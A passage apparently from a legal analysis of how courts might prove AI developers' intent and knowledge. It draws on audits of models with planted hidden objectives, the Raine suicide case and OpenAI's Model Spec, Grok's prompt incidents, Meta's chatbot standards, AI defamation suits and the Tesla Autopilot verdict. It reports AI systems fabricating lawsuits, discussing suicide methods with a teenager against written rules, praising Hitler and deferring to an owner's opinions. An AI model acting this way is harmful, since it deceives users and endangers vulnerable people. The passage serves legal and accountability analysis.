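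One team's failure is weak evidence that outside access is never enough. Because that team lacked both the weights and the data, the comparison also does not show which mattered more. In a larger 2026 study, AuditBench, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent did best with tools that relied only on questioning the model, although tools for examining its internals sometimes helped. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

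In both studies the researchers knew the model's objective because they had trained it in themselves. Nobody has a known objective to check against for GPT-4o, and its tendencies may be the combined effect of many rewards, with no single objective behind them. If an expert finds no objective, they may have missed it or there may be none to find.

### What a court might order a developer to disclose

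American states have started asking for some of this evidence. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it was cooperating with a coalition of attorneys general, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* describes a subpoena from New York's attorney general for records on sycophancy and on how the company keeps people using its service. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from the legal newsletter The Innovation Attorney, attributes the subpoena to 42 attorneys general and says it also covers model specifications.

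Documents about engagement may reveal what OpenAI wanted, but they are unlikely to settle what its models learned. A court that wanted evidence of both could order the developer to produce:

- the reward signals it used, the weight of each and the dates on which it changed them
- its instructions to raters, with a sample of the answers they scored
- test results for the versions it rejected as well as those it released, with the reasons for each choice
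- the testers' notes and the record of who approved the launch
- a preserved copy of the version that the injured person used, with the training data, for experts to examine.

The last item is the most useful for working out what the model learned, and the developer will resist it hardest. The weights are among its most closely guarded trade secrets, and the training data may include other users' private conversations. A judge could meet much of this objection by letting a few named experts examine them on the developer's own computers under a duty of confidence. The order would have to come early, because a developer that replaces a model every few months may not keep the old ones.

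Even a successful audit would not show what the developer intended. Marks and colleagues planted their model's objective on purpose, but another developer could produce much the same model accidentally by choosing rewards carelessly. An expert who had only the weights could not tell which had happened, so a court would need records such as the developer's emails.

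## What system prompts and written behaviour rules can show

A written rule leaves investigators less to infer about a developer's intent than a training reward does, because someone at the company has already put the desired behaviour into words. Sam Altman told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI writes its Model Spec so that people can see "how we intend for the model to behave", according to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* in a suit over a teenager's death.

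Rules also have dates and earlier versions. If a company replaces "refuse" with "keep talking", somebody probably had a reason for the change, and a court can ask what that reason was.

### Why a rule may mislead

A model may not follow its written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) reports compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent in a test of 16 models against their own developers' published specifications, with the developers' models as judges. OpenAI (2025) admitted in its February 2025 Model Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

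A company can also write a rule for show, since customers, journalists and regulators read published specifications. The private instructions it gives its raters are therefore usually better evidence of what it wanted.

OpenAI's stated goals for its Model Spec include preventing serious harm and protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm". A rule against giving definitive medical advice serves both goals, so it doesn't prove that whoever wrote it was thinking about overdoses.

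### Raine v OpenAI

Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose death Florida also cites in its complaint, died in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT about killing himself. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, alleging, as Florida later did, that the company had rushed the launch of GPT-4o. In October they amended their complaint to argue that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on self-harm before Adam died.

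| Document | Ban on self-harm content | What to do when a user is in distress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidelines, July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | Nothing separate in the passage the family quotes |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | The model "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | Let users "feel heard", offer crisis resources, and "not change or quit the conversation" |
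| Model Spec, February 2025 | The same ban, in a section of its own | Be supportive, suggest further help when appropriate, and "never change or quit the conversation" |

#### The family's inference

The Raines argue that OpenAI replaced a clear refusal with an instruction to keep talking, five days before it launched GPT-4o in competition with Google. It then loosened the rules again in February 2025. Longer conversations suited its business, so they conclude that it deliberately gave up protection for the sake of engagement.

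They also say the new rules contradicted each other. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) quotes Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, as saying there was "a contradictory rule to keep it going" alongside the ban on encouraging self-harm.

Adam's use of ChatGPT rose steeply after the February change. In *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, the family's lawyers say he had a few dozen chats a day in January, of which 1.6 per cent contained self-harm language, and 300 a day in April, of which 17 per cent did. If "a few dozen" means 36, chats containing self-harm language rose from about one every two days to about 50 a day.

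#### What the documents support

The documents do show that OpenAI changed its approach on purpose. In several places, though, they don't support the family's account of the change.

The 2022 rule was narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the family describes in its complaint. It covered requests for "inappropriate content", and a boy who says he feels suicidal is not asking for content that promotes suicide. OpenAI also wrote the rule for people, since the instruction to "still take on a task" makes sense only for someone preparing or rating example conversations. OpenAI explained at the time that its guidelines outlined a few categories for reviewers, and that its models generalised from the reviewers' feedback.

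The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed self-harm from its "disallowed content" in February 2025. The May 2024 Spec had no list under that name. OpenAI introduced one in February and left self-harm out of it, as Ostrovsky reports, while keeping the ban elsewhere. The omission may still matter, because in the new version OpenAI separated topics that required refusal from those that required "extra caution".

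The family's lawyers also call staying engaged "the primary directive". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) made the ban on enabling self-harm a rule, which neither users nor deployers could override, while the instruction to stay in the conversation was only a default. The February version kept that order of priority.

The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks. In May 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts of it came from documents it had already used in training, so the new wording may not have affected GPT-4o at its launch. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, February 2025) describes the company's experience of applying the Spec to "serving users across the world", so the link between text and behaviour is probably stronger for Adam's last months.

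But according to the family's own complaint, ChatGPT first discussed suicide methods with Adam in January 2025, before the February revision. Both versions of the Spec include an example in which the model refuses that kind of request, so ChatGPT broke OpenAI's written rule when it answered Adam's questions about methods. Its answers are good evidence that the product was defective, but they do little to show that OpenAI wrote its rules to produce them.

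The family's argument is stronger for the replies that comforted Adam and invited him to keep talking. According to the complaint, ChatGPT acknowledges the emotion in these replies, then reassures him and continues the conversation, a sequence that matches the February text. It does match, but a model that had learned to please people might well reply the same way without any such instruction.

#### An innocent reading

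Someone who confides that they want to die may feel rejected if the model replies "I can't answer that." An instruction not to change the subject or end the conversation could just be meant to keep the model from dismissing people.

The examples in the February Spec support this reading. In the reply OpenAI marked as a violation, the model says it is uncomfortable and proposes another topic. In the approved reply, the model sympathises, suggests talking to someone the user trusts, and gives crisis numbers. OpenAI later described its aim as offering "a supportive space" while guiding people towards friends, family or professionals.

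The two instructions are also compatible. A helpline volunteer can stay on the line without helping the caller do anything dangerous. This may be harder for a chatbot over hundreds of messages, and OpenAI has since said that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

Specialists could still think OpenAI's approach was wrong. The complaint cites an open letter from clinicians, published after Adam's death, recommending that ChatGPT tell people it is not human, that it cannot provide the support they need, and that they should contact someone they trust or a crisis line. In the February Spec, OpenAI had marked a similar reply as a violation, which begins "I am not a therapist" and gives a crisis line. The Raines wanted ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when methods of suicide came up, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

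The innocent reading explains the words "change or quit" better than the engagement theory does. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI gave the model so little guidance for when talking has stopped helping, beyond telling it to advise people in imminent danger to seek immediate help. That gap looks more like negligence than a plan to keep suicidal teenagers online. If drafts showed that somebody proposed an exception for users planning suicide, and a manager rejected it because conversations would get shorter, the family's inference would be close to proven.

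#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it (Metz, *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death*). It also argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms of use.

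The referrals are decent evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted engagement regardless of the harm. The family does not really dispute them. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*, reports the family's claim that ChatGPT used the word "suicide" more than 1,200 times and pointed Adam to a helpline in only 20 per cent of those exchanges, which would still be about 240 times. The instruction to offer help evidently had some effect. But referring someone to a helpline does not protect him if the chatbot then discusses suicide methods with him.

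The argument from the terms of use is weaker. Terms of use are rules for customers, so they can show what a company wanted customers to do. But OpenAI had written detailed instructions for handling conversations about suicide, so its terms can't show that it failed to foresee such conversations.

Harrison Dupré asked OpenAI why it had changed the guidance and whether it had consulted mental health experts. In its statement, the company described its current safeguards and said experts had contributed to its parental controls, but did not answer either question.

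#### Where the case stands

The Raines' suit is now one of dozens of similar claims in San Francisco. In February 2026 a judge there agreed to coordinate twelve wrongful death suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By December Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, the families could lose their strict liability claims and would have to rely more on negligence, so how much care OpenAI took with its rules would matter more.

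No verdict or ruling on punitive damages has been reported in *Raine*. Edelson told Harrison Dupré that he expected to prove OpenAI acted with "full knowledge" that its changes would lead to deaths. The published rules come nowhere near proving that. The family doesn't need to prove it to get punitive damages, though, because despicable conduct in conscious disregard of safety would be enough. The decision to change the rules was certainly intentional, but it is harder to establish what the people who made it expected to happen.

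It also matters who those people were, because under section 3294 of California's Civil Code a company pays punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault or authorised or ratified the conduct. The state's Supreme Court held in *White v Ultramar* (1999) that managing agents are employees whose decisions ultimately determine corporate policy. Whoever had the final say over the Model Spec seems a good candidate, but the family would still have to prove that this person knew of the danger.

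### The Grok prompts

The Raine dispute concerns rules that reached the model mainly through training, so it is hard to tell which words had which effect. A system prompt, by contrast, takes effect immediately. Elon Musk's company xAI both develops the chatbot Grok and deploys it on the social network X, where it answers posts. In 2025, xAI had to explain several changes to Grok's system prompt.

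#### An unauthorised line

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. The next day xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said the change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated its policies and circumvented its review process. It did not name the person responsible.

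If that account is true, the line is good evidence of one employee's intent but almost no evidence of xAI's. A court should still see the edit log, because a company has a motive to say an employee acted alone.

The explanation also reflected badly on xAI because something similar had happened in February. Users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without asking. After that, xAI knew that one person could rewrite the prompt. The May incident is therefore better evidence about whether xAI had done enough to control access to the prompt than about its politics.

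#### The deleted line that may not have been to blame

In early July, xAI added an instruction for Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims "as long as they are well substantiated". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the instruction that day and stopped Grok from posting text replies.

On 12 July, xAI attributed the posts to a software update rather than to the line that had seemed the obvious cause. It said the update, on the night of 7 July, had brought back some old instructions for about 16 hours. These told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should keep its replies engaging. After removing the instructions and observing what changed, xAI concluded that they had led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values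 and to reinforce hateful views already present in a thread.

These lines show that somebody at xAI once wanted a provocative chatbot that held people's attention. They don't show that anybody wanted it to praise Hitler, and the qualification about substantiated claims is evidence against that. xAI appears to have revived the old lines by accident, but it wrote them deliberately, and a court could reasonably ask what xAI expected when it first told a chatbot to copy the tone of posts on X.

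#### What deletion proves

Deleting a line proves that the company controlled it and could have done without it. It also suggests that somebody suspected the line of causing trouble, but it doesn't prove that the suspicion was right, as xAI's experiments indicate, or that anybody had it before the harm occurred.

California's law of evidence bars claimants from using later precautions to prove negligence or culpable conduct, partly so that companies are not afraid to fix things. The state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v International Harvester* (1974) that the bar does not apply to strict liability claims. Repeating a mistake after taking precautions would look much worse than making it once, as it would with OpenAI's flattering update.

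The Raines make the reverse argument, that OpenAI revealed its motives by not restoring the 2022 refusal rule after they sued. This argument is weak for a similar reason, since OpenAI may have kept the newer approach because it wants long conversations or because it still thinks a flat refusal is bad for people in distress.

Some behaviour also can't be traced to a line in the prompt that could be deleted. Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. The programmer Simon Willison obtained its system prompt and found no instruction to do so, which means that reading the prompt alone would not have revealed the behaviour. xAI later explained that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and searched for what xAI or Musk had said.

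### Meta's approved standards

xAI could disown the May instruction because, on its account, nobody had approved it. Meta had a harder time with its own rules. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training its chatbots. Under these standards, it was acceptable for a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A chatbot could also give obviously false medical information, because Meta had "no policy requirement for information to be accurate".

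Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. A spokesman called the examples about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and the company removed them after Reuters asked about them.

Approval of a rule makes it much harder to blame one careless author. It can also help a claimant attribute the rule to the company, since the people who approve a policy are more likely than its drafters to be senior managers. Under the Australian Criminal Code, approval by a high managerial agent could count as express authorisation if the conduct was itself an offence.

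Unlike most rules, the example about children also describes the conduct in advance and mentions that the user is a child, so Meta could hardly argue that nobody there had imagined such a conversation.

Still, these were permissions rather than instructions. Meta stated in the document that the standards did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" outputs. They are therefore strong evidence of what Meta would tolerate, but much weaker evidence that it wanted romantic conversations with children. Tolerance is enough for some legal rules, including recklessness where the person knows the risk.

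Approval of a long document also does not prove that each approver read every line. A lawyer might have checked the pages on defamation and never read the ones on children. Meta's claim of error would be more believable if its records showed that somebody added the examples after the sign-off. The claim would not be believable at all if a reviewer had objected to the examples and been overruled.

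### Instructions that deployers write

OpenAI, xAI and Meta were all running their own chatbots. When a different company deploys the model, the system prompt is that company's instruction, so a court should not treat it as evidence of what the developer wanted.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out which instructions a deployer (OpenAI's term is "developer") can override. Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot had run on an OpenAI model under the February 2025 version. By default, the model was supposed to give medical information without definitive advice, and to add a short disclaimer or suggest qualified help. The chain could have explicitly switched off that default, but not the ban on encouraging self-harm.

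If the chain used its prompt to instruct the chatbot to answer yes or no and never mention a pharmacist, it removed a protection that OpenAI had supplied. This would resemble the Australian college's decision to stop phoning its applicants, provided the chain knew the protection existed. If nobody there had read the Spec, the instruction would show that the chain didn't want referrals, but not that it knew it was removing a protection. OpenAI would have to explain why it let customers remove the default.

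The exact wording of an instruction affects what it can show about intent. If a companion app instructs its chatbot to keep users talking and never be the first to say goodbye, that is direct evidence that the deployer wanted longer conversations, but not that it wanted lonely people to become dependent. The families suing OpenAI have had to infer that first aim from flattery and follow-up questions.

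A company might instruct its AI system never to suggest a pharmacist because of the cost of phone calls. An instruction never to suggest a suicide helpline is much harder to explain, because whoever wrote it must have imagined a customer who might need one.

Keeping a system prompt secret is weak evidence of bad intent. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2024 Spec that deployers may want to hide their prompts because they consider them intellectual property, or because "they might be embarrassed by the exact contents". Most prompts are confidential for ordinary commercial reasons. It would be stronger evidence if a deployer hid one line from its own compliance team and showed them the rest.

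A claimant should also ask for everything the model received, not just the deployer's prompt. OpenAI can insert its own system messages, and its customers may not know about them. An investigator with the whole input could remove one line at a time and ask the model the same questions again, as xAI did. If the pharmacy's chatbot recommended a pharmacist in 60 per cent of its answers without the chain's instruction and 5 per cent with it, the instruction had an effect. Whether the chain knew about it would depend on whether it had run a similar test or read its own logs.

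### Principles in place of detailed rules

OpenAI wrote down the line about not quitting the conversation, so a claimant can cite it. Claimants in future cases may have fewer such lines to cite. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care) and retired much of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI argued in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

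Intent could be harder to read when written values conflict. Suppose a distressed user has been talking to ChatGPT for three hours and wants to continue. Respect for human agency might be a reason to go on, while care might be a reason to suggest ringing a friend. If the conversation ends badly, OpenAI could say that the model misjudged the situation, and a claimant could say that it did what faithfulness to the user required. The text alone would not show which of them was right.

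The loss may be smaller than it seems, because the old, detailed wording on suicide did not establish what OpenAI wanted either. OpenAI has also kept firm boundaries that users and deployers cannot override, and a change to one of those would be as easy to date as before.

To train a model on the word "care", a developer must decide what caring answers look like. Those decisions appear in its training examples, its tests and its instructions to raters. If the instructions favour continuing a three-hour conversation, they are better evidence of the developer's priorities than the published value is. Courts will therefore need these internal materials more often.

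The change may make written instructions more important for deployers. OpenAI now treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, so a model that follows the new Spec should give the pharmacy chain's instructions considerable weight.

### Questions to ask about a written rule

1. Who wrote it? An engineer's late-night edit, a template copied from a supplier and a policy team's draft are evidence about different people.
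2. Who approved it, and what did they read? A signature on the particular line is worth more than one on a 200-page document. Rejected drafts and objections are worth more still.
3. When was it in force? Compare the date with the training of the model, the product's launch and the injury. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose family has also sued OpenAI, died in April 2026, so the rules that applied to Adam Raine may not be the ones that matter in his case.
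4. What did it cover, and what outranked it? Check whether it was an instruction, a permission or a default, whether it addressed this risk or another one, and whether a deployer could switch it off.
5. Did anybody test it? Look for results with and without the rule, in conversations as long as the ones people really have. If the company never tested a rule about suicide, that is evidence of carelessness, and perhaps of a rule written for show.
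6. Did the model's behaviour follow it? If it did, the rule helps to explain the harm. If the model regularly broke the rule, find out when the company noticed and what it did next.

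## What known failures and the decision to release can show

Every company that sells a language model knows that the model makes mistakes. How much that knowledge proves in court depends on how closely it matches the mistake that caused the harm.

The manager of the pharmacy's chatbot might know only that chatbots sometimes get things wrong. She might know from a test report that hers tends to approve the paracetamol combination. Or she might have read a complaint about one answer to one customer.

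| What the company knew | Pharmacy example | What it can help to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system sometimes fails | Chatbots make mistakes | That harm was foreseeable, so a careful company would have tested the system and warned people |
| It fails in a certain way for certain people (a known failure mode) | It approves double doses of paracetamol for customers with flu | Recklessness, or the conscious disregard needed for punitive damages, if the risk was serious and somebody responsible understood it |
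| It made this particular error | It told a named customer on Tuesday to take both medicines | Actual malice in a defamation case, or knowledge of a continuing danger that the company could have stopped |

A claimant who sues for negligence can win without proving any of this knowledge. A public figure who sues for defamation has the heaviest burden, because they must prove actual malice, which means that someone knew the particular statement was false or seriously doubted it. That is difficult to show when a machine wrote the statement a second before the reader saw it.

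### Walters v OpenAI

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a news site about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. Riehl first pasted in parts of the legal complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it only a link. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links, but when he kept trying, it produced a summary anyway.

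In this version, the foundation's founder was suing a radio host named Mark Walters for embezzling its money, though Walters had nothing to do with the real lawsuit. Riehl asked for the passage about Walters, and ChatGPT made one up. According to Walters's lawyers, ChatGPT then invented an entire complaint, with the wrong case number (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*).

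Riehl sat on the foundation's board and established within an hour and a half that the story was false. Walters still sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025, Georgia state court judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown any fault by OpenAI, and that he had suffered no damage.

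#### Why general awareness did not prove negligence

OpenAI's evidence of care came mainly from an expert witness, Jules White. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) cites his opinion that the company had "gone to great lengths" to reduce hallucinations, including by training its models with human feedback. White also said that every major public model hallucinates, and that nobody can check each answer for accuracy as the model generates it. OpenAI had warned Riehl about errors when he signed up, in its terms of use, and directly below the box where he typed.

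Walters did not call an expert of his own. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it made things up. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every error however hard it had tried to prevent it. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* explains that the test under Georgia law was what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Walters had offered no evidence about that.

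The ruling makes sense given such one-sided evidence, but it shouldn't protect every developer that tries to reduce errors. Law professor Eric Goldman points out in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it. A better-prepared claimant could have proposed a specific precaution. For example, ChatGPT had correctly told Riehl that it couldn't read the document, and an expert might have testified about whether OpenAI could have trained it to stick to that answer.

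#### Why it did not prove actual malice

Cason held that Walters was a public figure and therefore also had to prove actual malice. Walters relied on OpenAI's awareness of hallucination and on Sam Altman's remark that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Nobody at OpenAI had seen the answer Riehl received, and Cason held that Walters's evidence did not show anybody there could have known it was likely to be wrong.

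Suppose 2 per cent of ChatGPT's statements about people are false. Somebody who knows only that figure should believe that any given statement is probably true. A general error rate can therefore be a good reason to warn users without giving anyone serious doubts about a particular statement.

*St. Amant* supports a reasonable argument the other way. In that case, the Supreme Court said that a publisher may be reckless if it has obvious reasons to doubt its informant. A newspaper that printed every tip from a known fantasist could not defend itself by saying that it had never considered whether a particular tip was true. The comparison with ChatGPT depends on how often it answers requests like Riehl's incorrectly. If OpenAI's tests had shown that ChatGPT invented the contents of unreadable links 80 per cent of the time, people at the company would have known before Riehl asked that an answer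 like the one he received was probably false. Walters produced no evidence of that kind, so the court could consider only OpenAI's general awareness that ChatGPT could make mistakes.

OpenAI suggested in its brief that Walters was "highly unlikely" ever to prove actual malice, because he was challenging a computer's output. The Dallas Bar Association (2026) also sees a conceptual problem in applying a test about a human's state of mind to a language model. But the test can apply to a human who learns what the model has written and lets it keep writing it. Walters never gave OpenAI the chance to stop the error, because he did not tell the company about it before he sued. He and Riehl later tried to make ChatGPT repeat the error, and there is no evidence that it ever did.

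### What changes after a complaint

Two people who say they did complain are now suing Google. Judges have refused to dismiss the claims in both cases, but at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so neither judge has found that Google did anything wrong.

#### Keene v Google

James Keene went to prison for a drug conspiracy in the 1990s and earned a pardon by helping the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer. In May and June 2025, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated that Keene was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. They cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain these claims. Keene complained three times, and he alleges that Google apologised each time and blamed its AI.

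Google relied on *Walters*. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin rejected the comparison in September 2026. He reasoned that Riehl had asked a chatbot to do a task and had seen many signs that the result was wrong, whereas someone who types a man's name into Google wants facts about him.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene amended his complaint in October to allege that on 15 June 2026 an Overview repeated a claim from the previous summer that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. If he had already reported that claim and Google had apologised for it, somebody at Google knew it was false. His other new examples are less useful. It may be unfair to call Keene a "former drug-dealing kingpin", but he pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy, so it is harder to show that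 anyone at Google knew the phrase was false.

An apology also proves only what its writer knew. If a customer service agent sent it from a template, it might not show that anyone had looked into the complaint. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October, and no later ruling has been reported.

#### Starbuck v Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, first complained to Google in December 2023 about false statements by its chatbot Bard. Google's legal department received two more complaints from him, on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October, accusing him of rape, stalking and other crimes. (He dropped an earlier suit against Meta, Claims Journal (2026) reports.)

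In July, the Delaware judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) refused to dismiss the case. She distinguished *Walters* partly because Starbuck alleges that he told Google about the problem before it published any of the 22 statements.

What Google knew depends heavily on the contents of the two complaints to the legal department, which neither side has shown the court. Four of the 22 statements repeated the claim that Starbuck took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. If he had already told Google that this was false, Google had notice of that particular error. But the AI also made other accusations, including that he had shot a man in the leg. If the complaints didn't mention that one, they could show only that Google knew its AI tended to invent crimes by Starbuck.

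That may still be enough. Someone who knows that an informant keeps making false accusations against one man has good reason to doubt the next one before hearing it. Proof that the defendant knew of a failure mode this narrow is almost as useful to a claimant as proof that it knew of the exact statement, though no court has decided the point.

Starbuck also has to find the right person, because actual malice must, as Adams explained, be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. As with identification, combining a lawyer's knowledge of the complaint with an engineer's control over the product would not be enough. Adams left open whether Google's legal department might itself be responsible for policing what the AI publishes. If it could not be, a company could protect itself by sending every complaint to somebody with no power to act on it.

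Some unusual evidence in the case comes from the AI itself. Starbuck says its responses included an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against him and a claim that it had given false information about him to exactly 2,843,917 users. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, asks what happens when a chatbot allegedly "rats out its maker". Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before Starbuck had a chance to gather evidence.

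A trial court should be much more sceptical of the chatbot's admissions, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, calls "red herrings". A chatbot ordinarily has no access to its developer's reasons for training it or to a count of the people it has misled, and it can make up an admission just as it can make up criminal convictions. Google's own records would be far better evidence. The blog takes the notice to Google more seriously and suggests that continuing to publish the statements after executives and lawyers knew they were false might amount to actual malice.

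#### Whether the company could have stopped the error

Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no rule that required this so early in a case. But whether Google could have fixed it is a fair question for a trial, because a company that cannot prevent a known error is in a different position from one that chooses not to.

White's evidence in *Walters* was that a developer cannot check every answer in real time. Blocking answers about one name is much easier. Google could stop showing Overviews for searches about Keene, with little inconvenience to anyone. In 2024 users found that ChatGPT would not write the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had complained that it falsely described him as a convicted briber. Such a block also affects everyone else called Brian Hood, but it makes it hard to argue that developers can do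 nothing.

After a complaint about a mistaken statement, an AI company has a new chance to prevent each repetition because its system generates the statement again for each reader, whereas a newspaper that discovers a mistake after printing cannot recall the copies it has sold.

#### Claims that do not require actual malice

A complaint can also help a claimant who only has to prove negligence. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google after an Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that customers cancelled contracts and that executives tried Google's correction tools without success. The company wants more than $100 million, and its case returned to a Minnesota state court in January 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. If the court treats Wolf River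 as a private figure, the executives' failed attempts to correct the error could be evidence of carelessness even if nobody at Google ever read the company's complaints.

A regional court in Munich, Germany, went further. It held Google directly responsible for Overviews that wrongly linked two local publishers to scams, and temporarily ordered it to stop, UTS (2026) reports. Such an order stops a practice without punishing anyone, so the publishers did not have to prove that Google knew the claims were false. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

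### Benavides v Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

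#### The standard and the evidence

The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for punitive damages, which Florida allows only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Gross negligence is close to recklessness. According to the jury's definitions, reported in Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), it means conduct so reckless or careless that it amounts to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, the life, safety or rights of people exposed to it.

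The main evidence was that Tesla knew drivers could misuse Autopilot and let them do so. Tesla could have used a car's location to prevent Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads (geo-fencing), but declined to. The US National Transportation Safety Board had recommended in 2017, after an earlier death, that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. McGee had repeatedly triggered Autopilot's warnings about inattention, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, so the car could detect his inattention but did not stop him from using Autopilot again.

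In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla acted in "reckless disregard of human life" (Fortune, 2025). According to a summary from the law firm Singleton, she also reasoned that Tesla could have solved the problem and that a jury could conclude it chose not to, in order to develop its product and make money.

#### The verdict

The jury found Tesla liable on 1 August 2025 but held McGee 67 per cent responsible. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's 33 per cent share $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

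Tesla's knowledge of a failure mode was enough for punitive damages, even though nobody there knew about McGee's phone or that junction in Key Largo, because the test concerned the danger to people on the road. Walters, by contrast, had to prove what somebody believed about a particular sentence. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case also had evidence that the company had turned down a practical fix, and Walters had no such evidence.

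Juries don't give reasons, however, so the verdict can't be treated as a finding on each piece of evidence. The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of withholding data from the crash, which may have turned the jurors against it. Tesla maintained that McGee alone had caused the crash, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's control of the speed.

A few months earlier, the Florida District Court of Appeal (2025) had ruled for Tesla in a case about another 2019 crash, in which Jeremy Banner died with Autopilot engaged. His estate argued that Tesla had put profit ahead of a danger it knew about, and Tesla replied that Banner was a tech-savvy software engineer. The court refused to let the estate seek punitive damages, partly because Tesla had warned drivers and Autopilot met industry standards. One way to reconcile the cases is that Banner had received Tesla's warnings,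 while Benavides and Angulo were bystanders whom those warnings didn't reach.

#### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, but she refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages.

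Electrek reports that a group of states has also backed Tesla, arguing that huge punitive awards deter useful innovation and that Bloom should have applied Florida's cap of three times compensatory damages. The punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation but only about 1.6 times the victims' total losses, so it exceeds the cap only if the court uses Tesla's share. The cap would then be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also wants the judges to reject the award, lists the appeal as pending, and no decision has been reported.

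### Warnings and system cards

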